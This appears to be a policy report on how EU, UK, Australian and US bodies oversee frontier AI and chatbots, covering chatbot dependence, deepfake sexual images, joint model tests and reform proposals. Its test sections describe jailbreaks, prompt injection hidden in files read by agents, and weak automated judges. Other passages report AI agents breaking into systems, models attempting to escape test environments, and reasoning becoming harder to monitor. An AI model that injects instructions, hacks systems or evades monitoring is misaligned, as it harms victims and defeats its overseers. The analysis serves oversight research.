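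Suppose OpenAI's DSA assessment includes a page, under the heading of public security, on people who ask ChatGPT for help with biological weapons. OpenAI could argue that this page also counts towards its AI Act duties. The argument should fail if the page only describes how often users ask such questions. The AI Act requires tests of what the model can do, and other companies can use the same model outside ChatGPT. A recital also cannot override the Act's articles. But officials would need to compare the two assessments to notice the difference.

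### The DSA team and the algorithm specialists in Seville

Staff in DG CONNECT's directorate for online platforms would read OpenAI's DSA assessment. The AI Office is in the same department. In 2025 the Commission aimed to have about 200 people working on DSA enforcement by the end of the year, which would be more than the whole AI Office has now and about five times the size of its safety unit.

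The online-safety team is funded by an annual supervisory fee that designated companies pay the Commission, of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income, whereas the AI Office depends on the EU budget. A company with a profit of €10 billion would pay at most €5 million, and one that reports a loss would pay nothing. If OpenAI is still making losses, the online-safety team will have to supervise a large and unusual service without receiving a fee for it.

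The Joint Research Centre's European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) provides the enforcement team's technical support. The Commission opened it in Seville in April 2023 with plans for about 30 staff. Its data scientists, social scientists and lawyers examine companies' risk assessments, test algorithms from the outside, help with inspections and do their own research. The Commission can order a designated company to explain its algorithms and give access to them, so the specialists don't have to rely entirely on what users can see.

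A standard method in this field is to create test accounts. Researchers might set up accounts for imaginary 13-year-olds, let each watch different videos and record what the service recommends next. The method needs some changes for a chatbot. The same question can produce different replies, so researchers have to ask it many times, and some problems appear only after weeks of conversation. Safety specialists at the AI Office already know how to run large numbers of automated conversations, while ECAT has more experience studying how people behave on a live service. Mast expects supervisors to need both laboratory tests and evidence of how people in the EU actually use ChatGPT.

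The decision that created the AI Office requires the two teams to cooperate, but no public document explains which one leads if both want to question OpenAI about the same feature.

### An institutional gap?

Lena-Maria Böswald, who studies platform regulation at the think tank interface, argues in *Different Risks, Different Rules?* (2026), a paper on ChatGPT, that the main gap is institutional. In her view, the EU already has rules for many of a chatbot's risks, but some officials look at the model and others at the service, so both groups can miss a risk that arises from the two together.

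She proposes that both groups share a risk matrix. It might have a row for each harm and columns for the feature that causes it, the law that applies, the evidence and the team in charge. In the row for election misinformation, for example, the AI Office could enter how readily the model generates false information about candidates, and the DSA team could enter how many people ask ChatGPT about voting and which websites it cites. Empty cells would show officials what nobody had examined.

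This would cost little, and the Commission could start without new legislation. It would also help OpenAI give consistent answers to two sets of questions. But a matrix can only assign existing duties. If neither law requires a company to act on a harm, officials can record the missing duty but not create one. Whether Böswald is right that the gap is mainly institutional therefore depends on the harm, and the answer differs for two common ones.

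### Two harms in four jurisdictions

The first harm is teenagers' dependence on companion chatbots, which are programs that act as a friend or partner. The second is AI-generated sexual images of real people without their consent.

| Harm | Place | Who can act, and under what law | Case that falls to nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | EU | Commission, for ChatGPT, under the DSA; data protection authorities, under privacy law | A small companion app that handles data lawfully |
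| Dependence | UK | Ofcom, under the Online Safety Act 2023, for chatbots within its scope | A private companion whose replies are all legal |
| Dependence | Australia | eSafety Commissioner, under the Online Safety Act 2021 and industry codes | Dependence without sexual, violent or self-harm content |
| Dependence | US | Federal Trade Commission, under consumer law; states and courts | A teenager in a state without a companion law, before any harm that a court would recognise |
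| Sexual images | EU | Commission and national authorities, under the DSA and the AI Act; police | An image made privately and never shared, where national law does not punish making it |
| Sexual images | UK | Police, under criminal law; Ofcom, for services within the Online Safety Act | A provider whose separate image generator is outside the Act |
| Sexual images | Australia | eSafety Commissioner, police and courts | An image never shared, in states that do not punish making it |
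| Sexual images | US | Police and Federal Trade Commission, under the Take It Down Act; states | An image of an adult never shared, in most states |

### A teenager's dependence on a chatbot

In a hypothetical case, a 15-year-old talks to a chatbot for four hours every night, has stopped seeing friends and becomes distressed when the service is down. The chatbot remembers her worries, flatters her and asks her to stay when she says goodnight, but it has never told her anything illegal.

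For ChatGPT, the DSA offers the best route in the EU. Article 34 refers to both minors and mental well-being, but people disagree about whether the duty under that article extends to conversations in which ChatGPT does not search. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, told Politico that ChatGPT is "much more than a search engine". She fears that emotional dependency and addictive design fall outside the strictest duties. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may count as a "related system", which OpenAI would have to assess.

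Vermeulen and Lemoine have the better argument. As far as its published material shows, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a whole rather than by function. Users also reach search through the same conversation as everything else, so it would be odd to assess the risks of some replies and not others. However, Mast noted that the Commission had not published the decision itself by early September, and OpenAI could challenge a broad reading in court, as Amazon and Zalando challenged their designations.

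In July 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta over addictive design on Instagram and Facebook, after taking similar action against TikTok over features such as endless scrolling. Böswald called the TikTok case a "turning point", according to interface's *Politico*, because the Commission was treating addictive design as an enforceable risk for the first time. Making a chatbot ask a child not to leave is a comparable design choice. A remedy could be slow, though. The shopping platform Temu was fined €200 million two years after its designation, according to PPC Land, and the same interval would bring a decision on ChatGPT in about August 2028.

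The AI Act helps less. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Politico that the guidance on general-purpose models is "more focused on so-called existential risks than risks to fundamental rights". Harm to millions of teenagers would affect public health, which the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions, so The Next Web goes too far in concluding that a teenager's dependence is not a systemic risk. But the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and an older, smaller model can foster dependence by flattering a lonely teenager. The Act also bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of their age, but only if they distort behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, which is hard to prove.

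Suppose the girl uses a small companion app with two million European users. The app is far below the DSA's threshold, and it may not be an intermediary because it doesn't search the web or publish anything. Italy's data protection authority found another way to act in 2025, when it fined Replika's developer €5 million, partly because the companion chatbot had no effective age checks. But a company could correct its data practices and keep the features that make children dependent. Böswald's explanation works for ChatGPT, where two teams have powers and need to decide who will use them, but a shared matrix would not help with the small app because the gap there is in the law.

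Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act. In November 2024 it explained that the Act covers chatbots that search several websites, and services where users share chatbots or AI-made content with each other. A companion chatbot that talks to one person and offers neither this kind of search nor sharing is mostly outside the Act. Figueiredo and Brandstätter (2025) described chatbots as in a grey zone under both the British and the European laws.

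In February 2026 the British government said it would bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content. That would matter a great deal for a chatbot that encourages suicide, since encouraging suicide is a crime, but it wouldn't help the 15-year-old, because making a child dependent on a chatbot is legal. The AI Security Institute has studied emotional reliance on AI and may know more about situations like hers than Ofcom does, but it has no powers over the company.

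Australia's eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, has gone further. In October 2025 she sent legal notices to four providers of companion chatbots, including Character.AI, asking how they protected children. Since March 2026, industry codes that she can enforce have required companion services to keep sexual, violent and self-harm material away from children, and to check ages where the risk is high. Penalties can reach A$49.5 million. Age checks could incidentally prevent some dependence by keeping children off the riskiest services. But the codes concern the content of conversations, so a service that keeps harmful material away from children may comply even if they become dependent on it.

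In the United States, the Commerce Department's AI centre tests models for dangers such as cyberattacks and has no role in this case. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, ordered seven companies to explain how they measure and limit their companions' effects on children, but for a study rather than an enforcement case. California went further with a law that took effect in January 2026. At least every three hours, companion services must remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to AI and should take a break. The services also need a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and people harmed by a violation can sue. These duties address the 15-year-old's problem more directly than the European ones, though she could easily dismiss the reminders.

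Elsewhere in the country, much of the oversight depends on lawsuits filed after serious harm. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine, who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. A court can award damages, and its decisions can change how companies design their products, but parents usually cannot sue over a child losing four hours a night to a chatbot.

### Sexual images of real people

Regulators in many countries had to deal with the second harm at the start of 2026, when users of the social network X asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs. Grok posted many of the results publicly.

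The European Commission opened a DSA investigation of X on 26 January. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national DSA authorities, welcomed the investigation and called such images illegal and unacceptable, according to MLex's *Co-ordinated action needed on AI chatbot risks, EU digital regulators say* (2026). As a very large platform, X has clear duties. But Grok also exists as a separate app, and Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026) notes that the Commission can act against a platform that contains a generative AI system, but not necessarily against the system itself.

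EU legislators closed much of this gap by amending the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws that was final by August, according to Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026). From 2 December 2026, the Act bans AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers "nudifier" apps, and also general image generators if their providers have not taken reasonable measures to prevent such use. A company can therefore break the law before any victim finds an image online. Violations carry the Act's highest fines.

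National authorities enforce the Act's bans in most cases, but the AI Office supervises systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's own provider, such as Grok and ChatGPT. If Grok produced such an image on X in December 2026, the AI Office could ask whether the safeguards were adequate, while the DSA team could ask how X had assessed the risk and how fast it removed the image. Böswald's matrix would be most useful in cases like this, because two teams in one department would be investigating the same image.

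It is harder to act against someone who runs a downloaded open-weight image model at home. The AI Act's duties for users do not cover personal, non-professional activity. An EU directive on violence against women gives every member state until June 2027 to make it punishable to create such images and share them publicly. The directive does not apply if the person never shares the image, and in some countries no authority can act in that case.

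Since February 2026 it has been an offence in England and Wales to create a sexual image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, even if nobody shares it. Police can therefore pursue someone who makes such an image in private, if they learn of it. Ofcom opened an investigation of X in January but said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service, because of the way the Online Safety Act applies to chatbots. The planned extension of the Act to all chatbots is meant to fix this.

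Ofcom has sometimes had to use rules made for another purpose. In November 2025 it fined the operator of a nudifier site £50,000 because the site lacked proper age checks. The case concerned children's access to pornography and did not address the site's effect on the women in the pictures.

British law also hindered testing. Producing an image of child sexual abuse is a crime even when the aim is to find out whether a model can do it, so developers could not safely check their own safeguards. In November 2025 the government proposed letting authorised developers and child-protection organisations run such tests. This online-safety problem requires the skills of a model evaluator, and ordinary platform moderation would not find the weakness in time.

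In Australia, eSafety can order a service or a person to remove an intimate image, real or fake, usually within 24 hours. It can also go to court, and in September 2025 the Federal Court ordered a man who had posted deepfake sexual images of well-known Australian women to pay A$343,500. Two months later, a company behind several popular nudifier sites blocked Australian users after a formal warning from eSafety. The victims' images had often come from schools, so the block probably prevented some harm, although students can look for another site.

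The main American law is the Take It Down Act of May 2025. It makes publishing an intimate image without consent a federal crime, including when AI made the image. Since May 2026 platforms have had 48 hours to remove such an image after a valid request, and the FTC can act against those that don't. Like the Australian removal powers, the Act helps once an image is online. It largely doesn't cover a chatbot that gives a fake image of an adult privately to the user who requested it. Victims then depend on a state law against making such images, where one exists, or on action by their state's attorney general. California's attorney general investigated Grok's developer, xAI, in January 2026.

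## How the national bodies test and negotiate together

When Grok produced sexual images of real people in early 2026, the European Commission, Ofcom and California's attorney general opened separate investigations. The bodies that test AI models cooperate more regularly, through an international network that began work in November 2024. Its members develop test methods together and have jointly tested several models, but the network cannot compel companies to do anything. After AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026, some governments began to call for a stronger arrangement.

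### A network without "safety" in its name

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The AI Office holds the EU's seat, although France also has its own. In its founding mission statement, the network promised to cooperate on research, testing and guidance "in line with our mandates". The AI Office can therefore take part and keep all its regulatory duties, and the other members don't take on those duties by working with it.

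After about a year as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science at a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025. The United States had been the first chair, and Britain now took the new role of coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the group's evolving priorities and the need for the science of evaluation to keep pace with the technology. The headline of MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) emphasised the removal of "safety". The British and American institutes had both dropped the word from their own names earlier that year, so the change probably also made membership easier for the Trump administration to accept.

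### Three joint tests

In the first joint test, a pilot in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. In the part the Americans ran, the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. Two larger exercises followed in 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published reports to work out what each member did.

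| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore and Japan (languages); UK (cybersecurity) | Singapore (data leaks and fraud); UK (cybersecurity) |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in the language tests | Two unnamed models as agents; two unnamed open models for cybersecurity |
| Languages | 14 in one of the tests | 10 | 9 in the tests of data leaks and fraud |
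| Material | Three benchmarks | More than 6,000 newly translated prompts, plus cybersecurity tests | 156 tasks per language; 119 cybersecurity tasks |
| Other members known to have run models | – | Australia | Australia, France, South Korea and the AI Office |

In February 2025 the members tested whether two models' safeguards work equally well in different languages. Singapore's institute ran the prompts on both models, and the other institutes helped with translation and evaluated replies in languages their staff knew. A third model also evaluated the replies, so the institutes could check how closely automated evaluations matched human ones.

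Human judges accepted 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's. Most languages did slightly worse than English, but all came within about 10 to 15 percentage points of it. Safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest. But on privacy, English scored below the best other language, by about 8 points for one model and about 14 for the other.

The automated judge disagreed with the human judges on 18.9% of the Japanese replies and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. These error rates are as large as the differences between languages that the institutes were trying to measure, so a ranking based on the automated judge alone would be unreliable. Its most common mistake was to accept a reply that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* gives the example of a user who has a lock of another person's hair and asks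 whether it can be used for a DNA test. The model suggested getting legal advice, but also explained that the hair needed its root and proper storage. The automated judge accepted this reply, but the human judge did not.

People's judgements also depend on where they live. Canada's institute translated the Cantonese prompts for readers in Hong Kong, but its staff judged the replies from the viewpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts meant to be malicious no longer worked as tests under Canadian law. A difference between two countries' results may therefore come from their laws rather than the model.

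### Testing agents was harder

The July 2025 exercise tested AI agents with simulated tools, such as tools for reading files or sending messages. Some tasks were open requests for help with fraud. Others were harmless requests, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction. On average, one agent passed 46% of the tasks and the other 23%, according to Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*.

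An agent could fail by behaving dangerously, but also by refusing a harmless task or being unable to use its tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks went wrong for technical reasons. The pass rate therefore reflects both safety and competence. A more skilful agent could score better on the harmless tasks and still do more damage when asked to commit fraud.

The number of tasks was also small. For an agent that passes 46% of 156 tasks, the standard error is

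√(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 156) ≈ 0.04,

which gives a margin of about 8 percentage points either way. The institutes ran each combination of model and language only once, so smaller differences between languages could easily be chance. Automated judges did worse than in the earlier exercise. They disagreed with people in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

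For the cybersecurity part, the British institute, the AI Office and Australia's testers ran the same hacking tasks and changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the scores more than any setting did. On 45 of 79 tasks in the easier benchmark, one model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others, so a single attempt could have misrepresented its ability on more than half the tasks.

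One of the findings is probably out of date. Doubling the limit on how much text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, hardly improved the results. But newer models did a good deal better with a higher limit in the British institute's 2026 tests on simulated networks. Evaluators will have to recheck such findings as models improve.

### Who designs the tests and who runs them

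In all three exercises, the institutes that led the work also ran the models. Adan and colleagues found that in July 2025 the AI Office ran tests that others had designed. Kenya's institute, by contrast, wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore's institute ran them on its own platform and provided the scoring method. Adan and colleagues found no record of Canada running models either, so national wealth does not fully explain which institutes ran them. The published reports may leave out some of what the smaller partners did.

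Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. This would cost more and take longer. But Kenya's testers are better able than Singapore's to notice when an automated judge misreads Kiswahili, and they could correct the judge more easily if they ran it themselves. Running other people's tests also gives the AI Office useful practice for the evaluations it can now carry out under the AI Act.

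By October 2026 the network had published no further joint exercise, but its members had completed their first guide to good practice when they met in Seoul in July. The guide covers how outside evaluators should choose benchmarks, get the best performance out of a model and make their results comparable. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) still lists the United States as a member and describes the guide as building on a NIST publication.

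American participation has narrowed, though. The United States did not join the July 2025 exercise, although the other members used hacking tests that its centre had adapted. American membership in the network also did not stop the White House from asking companies in September 2026 to withhold new models from the British institute. Members can still share American methods through the network, but membership does not entitle them to access American models.

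### What a regulator can pass on

Every model the members have named in these exercises was open-weight. This made cooperation easier than it would be with unreleased models, because no company had to agree to share secrets with ten governments.

If the British institute tested a company's unreleased model by agreement and found that it could guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus, the institute would want the AI Office to know, because the Commission can request safeguards once the model comes under the AI Act. But passing on the results without the company's consent might break the agreement, and other companies might stop cooperating for fear that a voluntary test could lead to a fine. The company could send the findings itself. Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice must give the AI Office their independent evaluators' reports, which might include the institute's.

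Information going the other way faces legal limits. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, and anyone else who helps to apply the Act, to protect trade secrets, source code and the conduct of investigations. The Commission may exchange confidential information with regulatory authorities outside the EU if they have an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The British and American institutes are not regulators, so it is doubtful that they would qualify even with such an agreement. The article does allow for warnings, so the Commission could probably tell the British government about a dangerous flaw without handing over the company's documents.

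Consent from model providers would solve much of this problem. Competition authorities in different countries often ask merging companies for a waiver so that they can discuss the same documents, and the AI Office could ask providers for a similar one. A company with nothing to hide might prefer this to answering the same questions several times.

Some information is risky to share even when it isn't proprietary. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible about evaluations, but would withhold test questions on weapons and hacking as well as details of successful jailbreaks. This material could help an attacker, and developers may train models on tests that become public, making the scores meaningless. The AI Office also plans to keep some of its commissioned tests private. As a result, several governments may pay for nearly identical tests, although shared contractors such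 as SecureBio can carry some of their experience from one client to the next.

### The call from Finland and Norway

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, Finland and Norway published a joint appeal with other governments. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds.

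The leaders did not propose giving this institution inspectors or the power to punish, and did not explain who would make the testing mandatory. National bodies would still run evaluations and impose fines. The institution would take over some standard-setting, which the network and NIST already do in part. International verification and emergency meetings would mostly be new tasks. The AI Office can check a provider's claims for the EU, but no existing body can do so for governments worldwide.

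The first list of signatories covered 20 countries and the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries, perhaps because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) reported 26 signatories four days after the call was published, still without the United States or China. The first list included only half of the testing network's members: Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore.

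The Canadian Press reported in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) that the American government was rejecting any push to regulate AI at the time. This position fits the official duties of the government's testing centre, which include guarding against foreign rules that burden American technology. Without the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, an international institution could set standards but would struggle to verify what happens in those developers' laboratories.

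On 9 November, Finland joined other governments, researchers and large AI companies in a Paris declaration promising to test the most powerful models for dangerous abilities and share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, 2026, *Finland’s AI Safety Push*). Three days later, Norway and Britain agreed to cooperate on AI security and international governance (Cabinet Office, 2026, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*). Norway will also make the safety of the most advanced AI its priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027 (Nordic Defence Sector, 2026, *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair*). The promise to share warnings may be the most useful of these commitments in the short term, because governments can keep it without first creating an institution.

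### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Canada signed the Finnish-Norwegian call but also has its own plan for a Technology Stability Board for AI. Prime Minister Mark Carney raised it with other leaders, and AI minister Evan Solomon then discussed it with his counterparts. Solomon was working with the G7, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). On 3 December he said something needed to be set up very quickly because AI safety and cybersecurity were urgent (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

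The board's powers are still unclear. Its name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. Central banks, finance ministries and regulators use that board to agree on standards and review each other's progress, but its decisions are not legally binding. If Canada follows this model, the AI Office would still investigate companies and the national institutes would still test models, but they would lose some freedom to choose their own standards and would have to explain to their peers why they had not acted on a known risk.

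Three European organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, have asked EU leaders to support the board. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, a prominent computer scientist, also signed their open letter, which Uuk summarised in November. The organisations also want the EU to be able to check companies' claims about their computation use and evaluation results. This would also help an international board, whose members could compare evidence instead of relying on what companies had told each of them.

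The G7 is smaller and quicker than the UN, and it includes the United States. But it works by consensus, so the United States could block a board there or insist on a weak one. Canada could start with willing countries, as Finland and Norway did, but would then face the same problem of having few leading developers among the members.

### The EU's hopes after the midterms

The Commission renewed its push for a global AI agreement after the US midterm elections in November 2026, in which the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Voter surveys suggested that concern about AI and data centres contributed to the result. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarised, EU officials had failed to persuade Trump and hoped that his weaker position would make agreement more likely. The officials argue that fierce competition is leading companies to release powerful models without enough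 safety testing.

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global rules, though it would take time. Virkkunen is pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the UN. She said incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face often cross borders and are likely to happen again. The Commission has not published a draft agreement. It would have little reason to give up the AI Office's powers, and would gain more if other countries imposed similar duties on developers and exchanged evidence with it.

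The election result helps the Commission less than it might hope. The president negotiates international agreements for the United States, and a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. Trump can also veto ordinary laws, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Congress has more influence over the budget, and could use it to give the American testing centre more money and require the centre to publish its evaluations. That would fall well short of a global agreement, but it would give the AI Office and the other institutes more American test results.

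## Arguments over which arrangement works best

The Commission is asking other governments to adopt AI rules while people inside the EU argue about whether the EU's own arrangement works. Some want the AI Office to have more staff and powers. Others worry about industry's influence on the Commission, and some developers want industry to write more of the safety standards.

### Should the testers also enforce the law?

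The case for putting testing and enforcement in one body has four steps:

1. Officials can't judge a new model properly without access to it.
2. A company that gives access voluntarily can withdraw it, so the law has to guarantee access.
3. A dangerous finding is of little use unless someone can make the company act on it.
4. The people who made the finding understand it best, so they should work in the body that decides what the company must do.

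The British institute's loss of access in September 2026 is good evidence for the second step. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute before release and then, a few days later, committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company. Anthropic may have made both decisions in good faith, she writes, but oversight that belongs to regulators depended on that good faith.

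The second step, however, supports only a legal right of access. The UK Parliament could give the institute that right and leave fines to another body, such as Ofcom. The fourth step is the weakest, because expertise can move between organisations. In France, PEReN's specialists help prepare cases that the competition authority then decides. Even in the EU, the Commission decides cases, not the safety unit. The EU's advantage is that its testers and lawyers work in the same office and can discuss a finding the same day.

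One objection is that companies will be less open with a body that can fine them. OpenAI's lawyers might have advised against giving the British testers models that don't refuse requests if the testers could have used their findings to build a case against the company. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents that it found insufficient, as one would expect if companies are guarded with a regulator.

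But the Commission could then send formal requests, which the companies must answer fully and accurately, while the British institute could only have asked again. Legal powers are therefore a fair substitute for openness when officials know what to ask for, but a poor one when a company has noticed something odd in a model that nobody outside would think to ask about.

The other objection is that a regulator may end up with powers it lacks the skill to use, because good testers are scarce and civil services hire slowly and pay badly. The AI Office has had these recruitment problems, but enforcement powers did not cause most of them. Transformer reports that Britain deliberately freed its institute from much of the usual bureaucracy, and that the institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. The institute also began with £100 million, more than double the AI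 Office's €46.5 million. Like the British institute, the American centre has no enforcement powers, but it is much smaller.

A government body that stays out of enforcement can still lose staff. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, has worked with both the EU and British governments. He told Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* (2026) that several of his British government contacts had resigned with two weeks' notice or less and gone to OpenAI.

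*AI preparedness*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), recommends paying government AI experts nearly as much as industry does. Paying 40 specialists €400,000 each would cost the Commission €16 million a year, which the EU can afford. The Commission would have more difficulty explaining to other officials why their new colleagues earned several times as much as they did.

### Axel Voss and the speed of enforcement

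Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said on a Politico podcast that the European Commission's working methods don't suit a technology that changes as fast as AI, and that enforcement of the AI Act was "not on the level" he would like, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). He was speaking after AI agents had broken into Hugging Face. His criticism attracted attention because he belongs to the same party as Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president.

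Haberler's *AP'li Voss, AB Komisyonunun yapay zeka güvenlik risklerine yanıt veremediğini söyledi* (2026) reported on 25 September that Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had said the Commission was unable to respond to AI safety risks. This was a harsh verdict less than eight weeks after the Commission's main powers began. By then the Commission had sent formal requests to more than 30 companies, and its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents became public soon afterwards.

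Voss's complaint about working methods is more convincing, given how long the Commission took over its first DSA case.

He had also predicted the staffing problem. In December 2024 he said the safety and compliance units alone needed at least 200 people, more than the whole AI Office has now. But extra staff would not solve everything. According to Uuk, New York Times reporters who interviewed more than 20 people found that fears about Europe's competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation, along with shortages of money and staff. Von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to regulate more strictly, because it could be costly if other countries didn't follow, and even a larger safety unit would have to wait for their decision.

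Voss also complained that the EU had neglected liability for harm caused by AI, and other members of the Parliament have proposed adding liability rules to the Act. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers, such rules could help the hospital claim damages from the developer without waiting for the Commission to finish an investigation. Pressure on developers would then come partly from judges instead of depending on one regulator. But the hospital would first have to find out whose agent it was, and damages cannot make up for harm too large for any company to pay for.

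### How to rely less on the companies' word

Several proposals from autumn 2026 respond to the AI Office's heavy reliance on what providers tell it. Martino Lena's is the most modest. She argues that many of developers' safety decisions look technical but are partly about values, and that the Code of Practice gives developers too much freedom to choose which of these decisions to explain.

Her clearest example comes from OpenAI's system card for its GPT-6 Astra model. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests, which makes it harder to measure what the model can do. When it refuses a task in a test, it may be unable to do the task or merely unwilling. OpenAI decided to count refusals as successes. Suppose that another model, given 100 dangerous tasks, completes 40, fails 30 and refuses 30. Its score would be

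- 40% if refusals count as failures;
- 40 ÷ 70 ≈ 57% if the testers leave refusals out;
- 70% if refusals count as successes.

If a company's framework called for stronger safeguards at 50%, whether it needed them would depend on the method used. OpenAI's method is the most cautious because it is the least likely to miss a dangerous ability. But an official who compared OpenAI's 70% with a competitor's 57% might conclude that OpenAI's model was more dangerous, even though the two had behaved identically.

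Better science cannot settle every such choice. Experiments can measure how often a monitor misses something, but people have to decide what rate is acceptable. The same system card reports that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI released the model anyway, relying mainly on the model's training to behave as intended, and said it would not accept a further loss of monitorability.

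Martino Lena wants the AI Office to maintain a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life where developers cannot avoid such judgements. It could follow the stages already in the code, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. The next revision of the code would require providers to report what they decided at each point and on what principle. Officials could then see which companies consistently differed from the rest and ask them why, but would not prescribe the answer.

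The taxonomy would give officials a better idea of what to ask for. It would also make a company's choices easier to criticise, since outsiders could see that they were choices. Its main weakness is that a company could describe a reckless decision accurately and still comply. Companies might also learn to give bland answers, as they often do in risk reports. Those that hadn't signed the code would not have to use the taxonomy. The taxonomy makes sense as a first step because the office could begin with documents that companies have already published.

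In the November 2026 open letter to the European Council, which also backed Canada's proposed board, the signatories ask that the EU be able to check providers' claims about computation and evaluation results, as well as require disclosure. According to Uuk's summary, they argue that the newest models have acquired dangerous hacking abilities and that AI systems that escaped control have attacked computers in Europe. They also object that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves.

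Computation is probably the easier of the two to check. Suppose a company says that it used 8 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model, which would keep it below the Act's threshold of 10²⁵. Its records show that it ran 10,000 chips for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and the company used 40% of that capacity, the total would be

10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations,

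almost four times what it declared. The company might have used the chips for other work as well, but it would have to explain the difference. To check an evaluation result, officials have to repeat at least part of the test on the same version of the model, which takes skilled people and access.

The signatories also want the Commission to use the Act's "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to removal from the market and fines. They are right that companies will take the requests less seriously if no further measures ever follow. Still, each measure should depend on what the last one revealed, and a company that gives good answers should not face a recall meant to make an example of it. The letter is addressed to the EU's national leaders, who don't enforce the Act but strongly influence the budget that pays for the AI Office.

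Some of the Commission's official advisers want similar changes. On 16 November the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors published a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They recommend that Europe expand its capacity to evaluate AI independently of the companies and non-European actors that develop it. They also call for continuous monitoring, incident reporting and learning from near misses as well as accidents. Near misses matter because a model's failed attempt to leave a test environment, though harmless, may show its developer that the next version could succeed.

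### Hungary's inspectors inside the laboratories

Hungary's government has made the boldest of these proposals. It published an informal discussion paper in October 2026, and its science and technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, promoted the paper at a meeting of EU ministers on 1 December. *Tanács Zoltán* (Bede, 2026) describes the plan for a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts, who would join companies' work while a model was being developed and tested, and assess its risks. If they judged the model too risky, they could intervene, and might slow or stop its development.

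Tanács said Amodei had recently made similar suggestions, including that independent outside experts take part in development and testing. But Tanács thinks companies' voluntary commitments are not enough and that governments have to take them over. Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 supports his view, since a company that invites evaluators in can also restrict what they see.

FAST would fill two gaps in the present arrangement. Officials in a laboratory could notice problems that the company hadn't reported, and they could act before a model was finished. But the AI Act exempts research and testing, so the Commission would probably need either a change in the law or the company's consent to stop a model's development.

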